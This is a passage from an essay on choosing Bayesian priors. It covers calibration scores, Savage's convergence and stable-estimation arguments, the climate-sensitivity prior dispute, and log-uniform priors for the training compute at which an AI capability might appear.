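An author can't easily dismiss this kind of criticism as a difference of opinion. If she already knew about the other trials, the prior she wrote down did not reflect everything she knew. If she didn't, she does now, and has to take them into account. She can still argue that the other drugs are too different to be relevant, but that is a claim about chemistry and patients, which her critics can discuss with her.

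### Scores on past forecasts

Draper uses the case to support a second standard alongside coherence. A coherent analyst can use very strong prior opinions that later prove badly wrong, so he wants her to be well calibrated too. Events to which she gives a probability of 90% should happen about 90% of the time. He argues partly from his experience as a consultant, where clients do not invite back someone who keeps getting the answer wrong.

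Lindley describes a penalty score of de Finetti's for checking a forecaster's record. The penalty is the squared distance between credence and truth, the same measure of inaccuracy we used earlier. Weather forecasters have trained with such scores. The table compares four invented forecasters who predicted the same 20 events, of which 12 happened.

| Forecast | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 90% for every event | 0.33 |
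| 50% for every event | 0.25 |
| 60% for every event | 0.24 |
| 90% for ten events, of which nine happened, and 30% for the other ten, of which three happened | 0.15 |

The first forecaster would have done better by saying 50% every time. If her forecasts had been right and the events independent, the chance of 12 or fewer happening would have been about 0.04%, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The third is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell likely events from unlikely ones. The last is just as well calibrated and far more useful, so a score is more informative than calibration alone.

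Subjectivists disagree about how much a forecaster's track record matters. Goldstein, when carefully analysing an important problem, would follow his best judgement about the case even if a rule with a good record disagreed, though he would watch for gross misjudgements. That may suit an analyst who knows how much thought went into her prior, but a reader who does not know this may have little except the record to go on. If he learns that a forecaster's 90% predictions come true only 60% of the time, he has good reason to discount the next one, even if he finds no fault in the argument for it.

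Draper points out that we can objectively measure how well a method predicted past events, but we have to judge for ourselves whether the future will resemble them. A forecaster's good record of predicting benchmark results a year ahead might be weak evidence that their opinions on 10^31 FLOP are accurate.

### Whether a distribution can carry its reasons

Most of these criticisms require the author to give her reasons. Lecam (1977), in *A Note on Metastatistics*, objected that Savage's theory provides no mathematical way to communicate the reasons for an opinion. In his example, a statistician reports a density for a success rate θ that is proportional to θ^100(1 − θ)^100, which is centred on 0.5 and puts about 95% of the probability between 0.43 and 0.57. She might have started with a uniform prior and observed 100 successes in 200 trials, or she might have held this opinion without running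 any trials. Her readers cannot tell which from the curve, although some would trust the opinion more if it were based on 200 trials.

She could also report her original prior, the experiment and its result. Lecam anticipated this answer and thought that anyone who gave it would lose the simplicity of the Bayesian approach and concede that a probability distribution cannot convey all the relevant evidence. He compared the theory to a shopkeeper who assigns weights to his goods by comparing them by hand. The customers need to know whether he used his hands or a balance.

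A distribution does not contain the reasons for it, as Lecam pointed out, but its author can state them alongside it. Lindley writes a prior as p(θ | K), where K stands for what the person knows, and says that stating the conditions is as important as stating the uncertain event. K is only a label, so the person still has to explain in ordinary language what it covers. Goldstein says that good elicitation produces judgements "whose rationale is made explicit", much as scientists already justify their models. Lecam remarked that his objection was irrelevant to a purely "personalistic" approach, but he later added that even one person forgets her reasons and has to ask which experiments she relied on.

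The theory can also distinguish the two opinions in his example by their conditional credences, which the single curve doesn't show. Suppose both people learn that somebody invented the 200 results. The one who relied on them would return to her uniform prior, while the other would have no reason to change his mind. So they have the same credences about the success rate but different credences conditional on fraud. Still, nobody could write down all such conditional credences, so a short account of the evidence is much more useful.

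In his reply to Kadane, Berger says that a good elicitation can involve an enormous amount of discussion between a statistician and a specialist, and that a published paper can almost never convey all of it. Most subjective studies explain their priors only briefly, he says, so readers have to trust that somebody did the work properly. He finds a good objective analysis quicker to assess, because he need not check the parts that follow sound practice.

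This is a strong objection for models with thousands of unknowns, such as Berger's fuel-economy study. It matters much less for the compute forecaster, who has one unknown quantity and could probably explain in a few pages why she chose her end points and scale. She can't replace that explanation with an appeal to established practice, because Berger himself regards a flat prior on a transformed scale as a subjective choice.

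### When the reasons run out

Two people can go through all of this and still disagree. The doctors, for example, might still give probabilities of 1/12 and 1/22 for the eleventh patient. If the uniqueness thesis is true, at least one of them is mistaken, but they can't tell from the thesis which one. Goldstein thinks that reasonable people may disagree at this point. Gelman and Hennig, who want scientists to aim for consensus, accept that scientists can sometimes agree only that several points of view are legitimate.

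The doctors' disagreement may not affect what they do. If the drug is worth trying whenever it has at least a 2% chance of helping, both will give it to the patient. If side effects raise the required chance to 6%, only the first doctor will. Whoever is responsible for the patient then has to choose between their opinions, and can't avoid this by calling one of the priors neutral.

They could also collect more evidence. Lecam observed that people who disagree about a claim may still agree to test it by experiment, provided they settle beforehand which experiment to run and how to interpret it. If one of them changes his requirements afterwards, or something unexpected happens, the agreement is void. The doctors could agree to treat another fifty patients. If the drug helped five of them, their probabilities for the next patient would be 9.7% and 9.0%. The compute forecasters could settle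 their dispute with a training run large enough to reach the threshold, but nobody can run that experiment in advance. Smaller runs may provide some evidence, though the forecasters would first have to agree on what those runs imply about larger ones.

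## When evidence makes the choice of prior unimportant, and when it does not

Treating fifty more patients would bring the two doctors' estimates within a percentage point of each other, without either having to concede that the other's prior was better. Subjectivists think much of the agreement among scientists arises this way. People start with different opinions, see the same evidence, and end up close enough for practical purposes.

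### Agreement without a common starting point

Savage proved a theorem that shows how people who start with different opinions can come to agree. He was answering critics who held that science means finding out what is probably true by criteria that all reasonable people accept, and that a theory of personal probabilities therefore cannot describe it.

Suppose a new drug helps either 60% of patients or 40%. Each success is 1.5 times as probable if the true rate is 60%, and each failure is 1.5 times as probable if it is 40%, so Bayes's rule multiplies a person's odds on 60% by 1.5 for every success and divides them by 1.5 for every failure. If the true rate is 60%, a hundred patients will typically include about 60 successes and 40 failures, which multiplies the odds by 1.5^20, or about 3,300.

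| Starting credence in the 60% hypothesis | After 20 patients, 12 helped | After 100 patients, 60 helped |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.8% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 97% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 200 million | 1 in 300,000 |

Savage's theorem covers any list of hypotheses that give different probabilities to a series of observations, provided the observations are independent under each hypothesis. With enough observations, a person will almost certainly become highly confident of the true hypothesis, unless she gave it zero probability at the start.

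The person in the last row will eventually be convinced too, but she needs about 260 patients just to reach 50%. R. A. Fisher had argued that if large samples overwhelm prior opinions, statisticians ought to be able to draw conclusions from the data alone. In the London lecture that Savage and colleagues published, Savage called this a mistake, because opinions do not all converge at the same rate. However many patients a trial includes, someone could start with a nonzero credence so low that the trial leaves her unconvinced. In his book, Savage added that a planned series of observations can fail to reconcile opinions that are not extreme in any precise sense. He also stressed that evidence makes opinions similar but not identical.

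The table shows one reason for this. The believer's odds were 9,801 times the sceptic's before the trial and still are afterwards, because the data multiplied both odds by the same number. The two nearly agree after 100 patients only because both odds are now so extreme that the difference hardly shows in the probabilities.

They also agreed on the likelihood throughout. Savage thought people usually agree more about likelihoods than about priors, but he regarded the standard models as rough working tools. Suppose somebody takes 15 measurements, and the largest is as far above the second largest as the second largest is above the smallest. Everyone will suspect a faulty reading, which suggests that nobody fully believed the errors were normally distributed. People with different doubts about a model can draw different conclusions from the same data, and collecting more data may not resolve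 the disagreement.

Convergence is also less secure when the hypotheses form a continuous range of possible distributions for the data instead of a list. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) describes cases in which an arbitrarily small change to the prior, near the true distribution, determines whether the posterior ever converges on the truth. Analysts may then have to accept more sensitivity to the prior to be assured that more data will lead them to the right answer.

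### Weighing a potato

In the lecture, Savage asked his audience to imagine holding a potato and needing to know its weight. A person in this position may be very vague about her prior. She then weighs the potato on a good balance, whose errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 g, and it reads 174.3 g. Savage claimed that she can now treat the weight as normally distributed around 174.3 g with a standard deviation of 1 g, even though she never wrote down a prior.

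Her prior must be nearly constant close to the reading, and it must not be enormously higher anywhere else. Savage suggested a way to check the first condition. Suppose she learned that the weight, to the nearest gram, was either 146 g or 147 g. She would probably accept nearly even odds on either, which means that her prior is about equally high at both. With more questions of this kind, she might find that her prior varies by at most a few percent over any 10 g interval between 100 g and 300 g, and that it is nowhere more than 1,000 times as high as its lowest point in that range. She can know all this and still be unable to state her probability that the potato weighs less than 150 g.

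Because the balance is so precise, only about 0.00006% of the area under the likelihood curve lies more than 5 g from the reading. Even if the prior were 1,000 times higher there than near the reading, the posterior probability of a weight that far away would be at most about 0.06%. Within 5 g of the reading, the prior is nearly constant, so multiplying by it hardly changes the shape of the likelihood curve.

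Suppose one person's prior is flat in weight from 1 g to 10 kg, and another's is flat in log weight over the same range. Before the weighing, the first person gives a 1% probability to a weight below 100 g and the second gives 50%, so they disagree nearly as much as the compute forecasters. After the weighing, the first person's posterior is a bell curve centred on 174.3 g. The second person's is the same curve multiplied by 1/weight, which shifts it slightly towards lower weights because 1/weight falls by about 6% between 169.3 g and 179.3 g.

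When a prior changes this gently, it moves the posterior mean by roughly the variance of the measurement times the slope of the prior's logarithm. The logarithm of 1/w has a slope of −1/w, so the shift is

1² × (−1/174.3) ≈ −0.006 g.

One person's best estimate is 174.3 g and the other's is 174.294 g, a difference of 0.006 g. On a kitchen scale with a standard deviation of 10 g, the difference would still be only about 0.6 g, a hundred times larger because it grows with the square of the standard deviation.

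In 1963 Savage and the psychologists Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman presented this idea to other psychologists as the principle of stable estimation. A person may use a uniform prior to approximate her actual one when the data strongly favour a small region, and her actual prior is fairly flat within that region and not too sharply peaked elsewhere. Savage thought Jeffreys had presented this valuable approximation as an exact conclusion. The bathroom scale in *What is a prior distribution?* is another case of stable estimation.

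Savage pointed out that the two conditions depend on the person and the potato, so they can fail. Suppose she weighed a potato on the same balance yesterday and thinks today's may be the same one. Her prior then has a sharp peak at yesterday's reading. If that reading was 175.3 g and she is certain it is the same potato, her best estimate is 174.8 g, 0.5 g from today's reading instead of 0.006 g.

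If yesterday's reading was 169.3 g, her answer depends on how sure she was beforehand that it was the same potato. Two weighings of one potato should rarely differ by 5 g. Suppose she expects a different potato to weigh anything from 100 g to 300 g. If she began 50% sure, she ends about 10% sure, but if she began 99% sure, she is still about 92% sure, and most of her probability for the potato's weight lies around 171.8 g, halfway between the readings. *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* (2015) likewise finds that how much conclusions depend on the prior is closely connected to whether the prior conflicts with the data.

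### Decisions that suit different priors

People can often agree on what to do before they agree on the probabilities. Suppose parcels under 200 g go at a cheaper rate. Before the weighing, one of the two people gave a 2% probability to a weight below 200 g and the other gave 58%, so they might have bought different stamps. Afterwards, anyone whose prior meets Savage's conditions will buy the cheaper stamp.

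In his 1951 paper, de Finetti called such decisions "multisubjective" and used the idea to reinterpret his opponents' work. Frequentist statisticians look for conclusions that hold whatever the true value of the unknown quantity is. De Finetti accepted their mathematics but proposed reading the results as conclusions that hold whatever a person believes about that quantity. Subjectivists can therefore use frequentist methods to help people with different priors find a rule they can all accept.

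The strength of a rule's guarantee depends on which priors it has to hold for. According to de Finetti, the usual theory is the extreme case that allows for every possible prior, so its guarantees are weak. He imagined a rule that accepts every hundredth item in a series of defective items. The rule is wrong only 1% of the time, so it meets a 1% limit on errors, yet every item it accepts is defective. An inspector who wants a stronger guarantee about the accepted items has to exclude some priors, such as those of people who expect almost everything to be defective, and which priors to exclude is a judgement that others could dispute.

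### Evidence that only cuts off part of the prior

Even with a large amount of data, people with different priors may still disagree. Savage considered the problem of finding the centre of an interval one unit wide from measurements equally likely to fall anywhere in it. Each reading rules out every centre more than half a unit away and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. A thousand readings will usually cover nearly the whole interval and locate the centre very precisely. But suppose that, by bad luck, the lowest is 10.4 and the highest is 10.5. The centre could then be anywhere from 10.0 to 10.9, and the posterior is the prior restricted to that range and scaled up to total 1.

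The compute forecasters can expect evidence of this kind even without bad luck. Suppose developers have trained systems with up to 10^28 FLOP and the capability is still absent. If any run above the threshold would have produced it, the probability of this result is 0 for every threshold up to 10^28 and 1 for every higher one. Bayes's rule then removes the part of the prior up to 10^28 and scales up the rest by a single factor, so the relative probabilities of the remaining thresholds stay the same.

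Under the log-uniform prior, the evidence rules out two of the six tenfold ranges and leaves the other four equally likely, so the probability that the threshold lies between 10^28 and 10^29 rises from 1/6 (16.7%) to 1/4 (25%). The prior that is flat in compute gave only about 0.01% to thresholds below 10^28, so ruling them out leaves the probability of the next tenfold range at about 0.09%. The first forecaster's probability for that range was 185 times the second's before the evidence and is 278 times as large after it.

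The forecasters' medians move closer together, from a factor of 500 apart to a factor of 50, because the log-uniform forecaster's median rises from 10^29 to 10^30, while the other forecaster's was already near the top of the range. Further failures have the same effect.

| Capability absent up to (FLOP) | Next tenfold range, log-uniform prior | Next tenfold range, prior flat in compute |
|---|---|---|
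| 10^27 | 20% | 0.009% |
| 10^28 | 25% | 0.09% |
| 10^29 | 33% | 0.9% |
| 10^30 | 50% | 9% |
| 10^31 | 100% | 100% |

They agree in the last row only because both assumed at the start that the threshold is below 10^32 FLOP. If they had set the upper limit at 10^35, their probabilities in that row would be 25% and 0.09%.

Uncertainty about the tests also does little to narrow the gap between the two forecasts. Suppose there is a 20% chance that developers would miss the capability even if their runs had passed the threshold, perhaps because nobody thought of the right test. The log-uniform forecaster's probability then falls from 25% to 23%, and the other forecaster's stays at 0.09%.

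Savage mentioned the similar problem of estimating a danger from a perfect safety record. He thought such a record could give useful inequalities, such as an upper limit on the danger, but not a complete posterior that people with different priors would share. He called any theory that claims exactness in such cases "a false servant". Likewise, the compute forecasters can agree that the threshold is above 10^28 FLOP if they trust the tests, but any more precise estimate depends on their priors.

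### What could bring the compute forecasters together

The balance worked because its reading made weights that were either too high or too low improbable. Failed training runs count only against low thresholds. AI evidence would also have to count against high thresholds to bring the forecasters together.

The capability's first appearance would bring the forecasts close together. If it is absent at 10^28 FLOP and present at 10^29, the forecasters' medians become 3.2 × 10^28 and 5.5 × 10^28, which differ by a factor of only 1.7. By then nobody needs the forecast, though the result may help with forecasting later capabilities whose thresholds seem related.

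Smaller training runs might provide an estimate in advance. Suppose performance on easier versions of a task improves steadily with compute, and researchers extrapolate to a threshold of 10^29 FLOP, with errors that are normally distributed on the logarithmic scale. The log-uniform forecaster then assigns a 50% probability to the threshold being below 10^29, however large the errors usually are. The other forecaster's prior density rises tenfold with each power of ten on that scale, which shifts her estimate above 10^29.

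| Typical error of the estimate (one standard deviation) | Factor between the forecasters' medians | Probability below 10^29 FLOP, prior flat in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 10 | about 100 | 1.4% |
| Factor of 3 | 3.3 | 14% |
| Factor of 2 | 1.6 | 24% |
| Factor of 1.25 | 1.05 | 41% |

If the estimate is typically within a factor of two, the medians are close enough for many plans, but the forecasters still assign probabilities of 50% and 24% to a threshold below 10^29. An extrapolation over several powers of ten is unlikely to be nearly as precise as the balance, whose typical error was about 0.6% of the potato's weight. Climate scientists have had similar trouble with temperature records that were too imprecise to make their priors irrelevant.

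The forecasters may also disagree about the likelihood. If one expects steady improvement and the other expects the capability to appear suddenly, the same small runs may support a different threshold for each.

Evidence about other capabilities could be more powerful, because it bears on the shape of the prior itself. Suppose researchers list some comparable capabilities in advance and give each one's threshold a range of six powers of ten. A person is 99% confident that such thresholds are spread evenly over compute and 1% confident that they are spread evenly over its logarithm. Then one capability turns out to have a threshold in the lower three powers of ten. This is 500 times as probable under the logarithmic view, so her confidence in the first view falls from 99% to about 17%. A second such result would take it below 0.1%. Someone who began 99% confident in the logarithmic view would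 change her mind more slowly, because a threshold in the highest power of ten is only 5.4 times as probable if thresholds are spread evenly over compute. She would need three such results before she favoured that view.

These calculations require the forecasters to judge the capabilities comparable. The evidence is also easy to misread, because researchers can find a threshold only after a training run has passed it, and a list of known thresholds therefore leaves out the high ones. If forecasters counted only the capabilities that have already appeared, the log-uniform prior would look better supported than it is. To avoid this, they would have to list the capabilities beforehand and include those that have not yet appeared in the count.

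## A precedent from climate science

Climate scientists had a dispute of this kind in the 2000s over how to estimate climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet would eventually warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. Many gave every value up to some limit the same prior probability and considered this neutral. Critics replied that this prior was a belief, and an implausible one. The choice of prior mattered outside the field because economists were using the resulting distributions to estimate the cost of climate change.

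### Two scales for one quantity

Doubling the carbon dioxide traps about 3.7 extra watts of energy per square metre of the Earth's surface. The planet then warms until it loses that much more energy to space. The feedback parameter is the number of extra watts per square metre that it loses for each degree of warming, so

sensitivity = 3.7 / feedback.

If the feedback is 3.7, the planet warms by 1°C, and if it is 0.37, the planet warms by 10°C.

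Suppose a scientist is sure that the sensitivity lies between 1 and 10°C. If her prior is flat in sensitivity, her probability that the sensitivity exceeds 5°C is 5/9, or 56%. On the feedback scale, the same range runs from 0.37 to 3.7, and sensitivities above 5°C correspond to feedbacks below 0.74. If her prior is flat in feedback, the probability is 0.37/3.33, or 11%.

In *Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models*, Annan and Hargreaves (2020) report that most openly Bayesian estimates used a prior that is flat in sensitivity. They find no principled basis for this choice. Some scientists had defended it as representing ignorance, but anyone could make the same mistaken argument for a prior that is flat in feedback.

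### A rule for choosing the scale

Frame, Booth and colleagues recognized the problem in *Constraining climate forecasts* (2005). They used a simple climate model with two unknowns, climate sensitivity and the rate at which heat mixes into the deep ocean, and compared it with data on twentieth-century warming and ocean heat. A flat prior on sensitivity gave a very high upper bound on sensitivity, while a flat prior on feedback gave a low one. They concluded that any probabilistic estimate depends critically on the investigators' "subjective prior assumptions".

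De Finetti would have agreed with this diagnosis but not the remedy. Frame and colleagues proposed to remove the arbitrariness by using a prior that is flat in whatever quantity the user wants to know. For forecasts of warming in this century, they obtained a sensitivity range of 1.4 to 4.1°C with a median of 2.4°C, which they called "objectively determined".

The rule can give different probabilities for the same event when people describe it differently. Annan (2006), in *comment on frame et al*, gives an example in which an instrument measures a positive quantity X as 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the user wants to know X, the rule makes the prior flat in X, and the probability that X exceeds 3 is 2.3%. If the user wants to know the fourth power of X, the rule makes the prior flat in that, and the probability that it exceeds 81 is 7.8%. But the fourth power of X exceeds 81 exactly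 when X exceeds 3. Someone who bet by this rule would sell a $100 bet on the first claim for $2.30 and buy one on the second for $7.80, and would lose $5.50 whatever X turned out to be.

Berger's priors also depend on the question, but his defence of them does not extend to flat priors on a convenient scale.

### Why the data did not settle it

Frame and his co-author Myles Allen had presented their argument in 2004 at a workshop of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Lewis (2014) reports in *Paper justifying AR4’s use of a uniform prior for estimating climate sensitivity* that the IPCC adopted their proposal in its 2007 report and used priors flat in sensitivity.

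Some studies used a uniform prior for climate sensitivity that allowed values up to 20°C. Annan pointed out that anyone with such a prior believes the sensitivity is ten times as likely to lie between 10 and 20°C as between 2.5 and 3.5°C. In *once more into breech dear friends once* (2008), he wrote that he knew of nobody who had defended a uniform prior as a reasonable judgement about anything, although the second draft of the IPCC report still described it as representing no knowledge beyond the range of possible values.

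A strange prior does little harm when stable estimation applies, as it did for Savage's potato. It did not apply here, because the data were much better at ruling out low sensitivities than high ones. Suppose a study estimates the feedback at 2.3, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 0.7. Sensitivities of 10 and 20°C correspond to feedbacks of 0.37 and 0.185, which are hard to distinguish with errors that large. The likelihood at 20°C is almost half as high as at 10°C, and even an infinite sensitivity, with a feedback of zero, has a fifth of the likelihood of 10°C. The posterior falls only slowly beyond 10°C, so the probability of high sensitivities depends heavily on the upper limit of the prior.

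The table shows the results of combining this one study with each of four priors. The half-Cauchy prior, which Annan and Hargreaves used in 2020, has a density proportional to 1/(1 + (S/5)²), where S is the sensitivity in degrees. It gives a 50% probability to values above 5°C and has a long tail, so it doesn't rule out high values in advance.

| Prior | Probability above 5°C after the study | 95% upper bound |
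|---|---|---|
| Flat in sensitivity, 0 to 20°C | 18% | 12.3°C |
| Flat in sensitivity, 0 to 10°C | 11% | 6.9°C |
| Half-Cauchy | 7% | 5.8°C |
| Flat in feedback | 1% | 3.2°C |

The published estimates differed as widely. In 2006 Forster and Gregory analysed satellite data with assumptions that amounted to a prior that was nearly flat in feedback. Lewis reports that the IPCC restated their result in 2007 with one that was flat in sensitivity, which raised the 95% upper bound from about 3.5°C to 14.2°C.

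Frame and colleagues had also confused a probability density with a likelihood in their own study, and they acknowledged this in a *Correction* (2014) after Lewis pointed it out. Fixing this and a second error raised their upper bound under the flat prior from 11.6 to 14.5°C. They maintained that their central conclusion about the importance of prior assumptions still stood, and the size of these gaps supports that conclusion.

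These differences also affected economic estimates. Annan found that lowering the upper limit of the flat prior from 20 to 10°C could change the expected cost of climate change by a factor of more than two. Consecutive papers by the same authors had used these two limits.

### The alternative priors

Annan and Hargreaves spent several years trying to publish their criticism, which appeared in full online in 2009 and in print in 2011. According to sylas in *A low likelihood for high climate sensitivity*, their argument treated probabilities as degrees of belief.

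Curry (2011), in *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity*, describes how Annan and Hargreaves tested different priors. They first showed that the results from a flat prior depend strongly on its upper limit. They then tried priors meant to represent reasonable opinion, one based on a survey of experts and another with a long Cauchy tail. With these, the 95% upper bound on climate sensitivity was close to 4°C and well below 6°C. The IPCC had called a sensitivity between 2 and 4.5°C "likely", meaning a probability above 66%. Annan and Hargreaves suggested that the IPCC could reasonably give a 95% probability to values below 4.5°C.

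If experts' opinions already reflect the data, the calculation counts the same evidence twice. According to a reader's comment on Annan's 2008 post, the draft dealt with this by using expert opinion as of 1979 and only data collected later.

They did not claim to have found the right prior. In *uniform prior dead at last* (2009), Annan wrote that he did not believe a "simple glib solution" existed, and called their own Cauchy prior fairly pathological. Its tail is so long that, under some economists' assumptions about how much people dislike large losses, the expected loss from any extra carbon dioxide is infinite. They used it because it was pessimistic. If even this prior gave a moderate upper bound, the very high published bounds must have come from a still more extreme prior.

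Annan made the same argument when a reader proposed a prior that was bell-shaped in the logarithm of feedback. That prior gave a 2.5% probability to sensitivities above 370°C, which is absurd. Annan did a quick calculation, which he warned might be wrong, and found that updating this prior on the data still gave a 5–95% range of only 1.2 to 5.5°C. A subjectivist ought to defend a conclusion this way, by showing that people with very different opinions would reach something like it. The exact upper bound remained a matter of opinion, though, since 4 and 5.5°C are quite different amounts of warming.

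Other people gave physical reasons for their priors. In *Say a little prior for me* (2009), a post on Gelman's blog, the writer put most of his probability on a climate sensitivity between 0.5 and 6°C. He thought sensitivity could be near zero only if several feedbacks happened to cancel almost exactly, and he saw no reason to expect that. A reader who disagrees with this prior can dispute his reasoning about the feedbacks.

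Curry thought scientists knew too little about the climate system to justify Bayesian probabilities, and preferred methods that give a range of probabilities rather than a single distribution. She thought a precise upper bound could give economists false comfort. Annan and Hargreaves had conceded that no prior represents complete ignorance, but noted that economists were already using precise distributions. Criticizing those distributions was useful even if Curry was right that no single distribution was justified.

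### The objective Bayesian answer

Lewis agreed that the flat prior in sensitivity was wrong, but he also rejected the alternatives because he thought they would all bias the result. He wanted an estimate based only on the study's own data, and used Jeffreys's rule to get it. If the data measure feedback with a constant error, the rule gives a prior that is flat in feedback, which makes its density on the sensitivity scale proportional to 1/S².

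The resulting prior fell even faster for the two-unknown model that Frame and colleagues had used. At typical rates of ocean mixing, the prior's density at 5°C was less than a hundredth of its peak. Lewis expected most climate scientists to call this ridiculous, because it seems to rule out a high sensitivity before anyone has looked at the data. He replied that they were misreading the prior. Its shape reflects how much information the data provide at each value of sensitivity, which is little at high values, and does not describe what anybody believes.

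The method gave a median climate sensitivity of 2.4°C. A frequentist method that uses no prior gave very similar results, which was evidence that his method worked as intended. Using a flat prior in sensitivity instead raised the median by almost 50% and nearly tripled the upper bound.

Annan and Hargreaves objected in 2020 that a Jeffreys prior gives no probability to events about which the observations are uninformative. They called this a "see no evil" approach, because being unable to observe something is no reason to rule it out. In the table's example, the prior that is flat in feedback leaves only a 1% probability above 5°C, partly because the study is so bad at measuring sensitivities in that range. A city planning its sea defences would not want to treat high sensitivity as unlikely for that reason.

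Lewis and his critics were partly answering different questions. Frame and colleagues had assumed that users want to know what they could conclude from a study if they had no earlier knowledge, and Lewis agreed that this is normal in science. Annan thought users want the best estimate from all available knowledge. Lewis's method is a reasonable convention for reporting one study, but anyone who acts on the 1% needs more than the convention to support it.

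His approach is harder to reconcile with the subjectivist view when there are several studies. A subjectivist uses the posterior from one study as the prior for the next. Lewis says this does not generally combine the evidence correctly, and he and Grünwald instead derive a new prior for the combined evidence. The prior for sensitivity then depends on which studies the analyst plans to combine, much as Jeffreys's prior for a coin depends on when the experimenter plans to stop tossing.

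### What changed and what did not

More evidence made the prior matter much less. *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) combined studies of individual feedbacks, the historical record and evidence about past climates. All three made a sensitivity below 2°C hard to believe. The cooling of the last ice age was the strongest evidence against values above 4.5°C, which the historical record did little to rule out. The team, which included Annan and Hargreaves, chose its own prior and got a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9°C. It reported that plausible changes to its assumptions kept the range within 2.3 to 4.5°C.

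The choice of prior matters less when the evidence is stronger, as an invented example shows. Suppose the combined data put the feedback at 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The 95% upper bound is then 4.2°C with a prior that is flat in feedback and 4.7°C with one that is flat in sensitivity up to 10°C. For the single study in the table, the same two priors gave 3.2 and 6.9°C. Raising the second prior's limit from 10 to 20°C now makes almost no difference, because the data exclude sensitivities that high.

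Combining evidence also requires judgement. *Comment on "Using multiple observationally-based constraints to estimate climate sensitivity"* (Henriksson, Arjas and colleagues, 2010) criticized an earlier paper by Annan and Hargreaves for assuming that the several sources of evidence it combined were independent. If two studies share an error, treating them as independent makes the result too precise. *Use of Jeffreys prior in estimating climate sensitivity* (2015), another post on Gelman's blog, finds no reason to give the likelihood special status, since it rests on modelling assumptions too.

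Reporting improved as well. According to Lewis, the IPCC's next report printed Forster and Gregory's result on its original basis beside the version with the flat prior, so readers could see how much the prior mattered. Researchers also began to look for priors that had been used without being stated. Annan and Hargreaves found several in 2020, in studies that had treated a measurement and its error as a probability distribution for the true value. They illustrate the mistake with a stopwatch that is typically wrong by a quarter of a second. If someone times a stone falling from a man's head to the ground at 0.6 seconds and interprets the result this way, she must assign a 16% probability to the man being less than 60 cm tall. Ikefuji and Magnus (2020) applied Good's method to a committee's published conclusions about climate sensitivity, working backwards to the prior they implied.

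Nobody has settled which prior is correct, or whether a correct one exists. Lewis said in 2014 that flat priors on climate sensitivity had remained common after 2007, and objective Bayesians have since used a prior derived from a rule to reanalyze the evidence that Sherwood and colleagues used. The two sides can tolerate this disagreement more easily than they could in 2005 because the choice of prior now matters less.

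### How far the comparison goes

Like the climate scientists of 2005, the compute forecasters have evidence that counts mainly against low values, so the upper limit of the prior strongly affects the answer.

But the climate scientists had several kinds of quantitative evidence about the same parameter. Climate sensitivity affects temperatures measured today, and it affected those of the last ice age. The scientists could also start from a physical calculation that, without amplifying or damping effects, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by a little over 1°C. The forecasters have no comparable calculation for a capability that does not yet exist, and they would first have to agree on how any indirect evidence bears on its threshold. The success of the 2020 assessment is therefore weak evidence that the forecasters' disagreement will shrink before the capability appears.

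## What a prior over log compute claims about AI

Climate scientists who disagreed about a prior could argue about the physics behind it. To argue about a log-uniform prior for the compute threshold of an AI capability, we first need to identify the three claims about AI that it combines: the logarithm is the right scale, probability is spread evenly along that scale, and the threshold lies between the chosen end points. A person can accept the first claim and reject either of the others.

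### Scale, level and end points

The first claim is that equal ratios of compute are comparable steps towards the capability. For our forecaster, going from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP is as big a step as going from 10^31 to 10^32, although the second adds 100,000 times as many operations. This claim has to be about more than the axis of a chart, because we can plot any prior on any scale.

The second claim is that each tenfold increase in compute is equally likely to bring the capability. Someone who thinks in powers of ten can easily reject this. If his prior is a bell curve on the log scale, centred on 10^29 with a standard deviation of one power of ten, he gives 68% to the range from 10^28 to 10^30, while the forecaster gives it 33%.

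The end points set the height of the whole distribution. If the forecaster moves her upper end from 10^32 to 10^38 FLOP, she has twelve tenfold ranges instead of six, and the probability of each falls from 16.7% to 8.3%. Her median rises a thousandfold, from 10^29 to 10^32. She still thinks the six original ranges are equally likely, but she is now only 50% sure that the threshold lies in one of them.

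Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, warned that an arbitrary end point makes the probability of each step arbitrary, so he thought people should use a uniform distribution only if they know of a point by which success is very likely. He tried a log-uniform prior for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. His lower end was 10^21 FLOP, roughly what a human brain computes in two weeks, because developers would need to run a system for at least that long to get it working. His upper end was 10^41 FLOP, an estimate of all the computation in animal nervous systems over the course of evolution. He reserved 20% for thresholds above that, which left 4% for each of the 20 tenfold ranges between the two ends.

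Both reasons are open to dispute, but the forecaster has not yet given a reason for stopping at 10^32. Developers may reach that level within a decade. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts the largest training runs of 2026 at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and describes three scenarios for 2035, with runs of 10^31.4, 10^32.1 and 10^35.5 FLOP. The lowest figure assumes that growth continues at its rate since 2012, about 3.5-fold a year. The forecaster's prior treats a run of 10^32 FLOP as certain to be large enough, so if she can imagine such a run failing, her upper limit is too low.

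### What supports the logarithm

A defender of the logarithm could begin with the record of recent systems. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Time horizons have doubled every four to seven months. At 3.5-fold growth a year, training compute rises tenfold in about 22 months, so each tenfold rise has come with tasks roughly 9 to 45 times as long. If both trends are steady, equal ratios of compute have come with equal ratios of task length, as the first claim would lead us to expect.

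This is weak evidence about compute itself, because algorithms and data improved over the same years. Any two quantities that grow exponentially will show this pattern, whether or not one causes the other.

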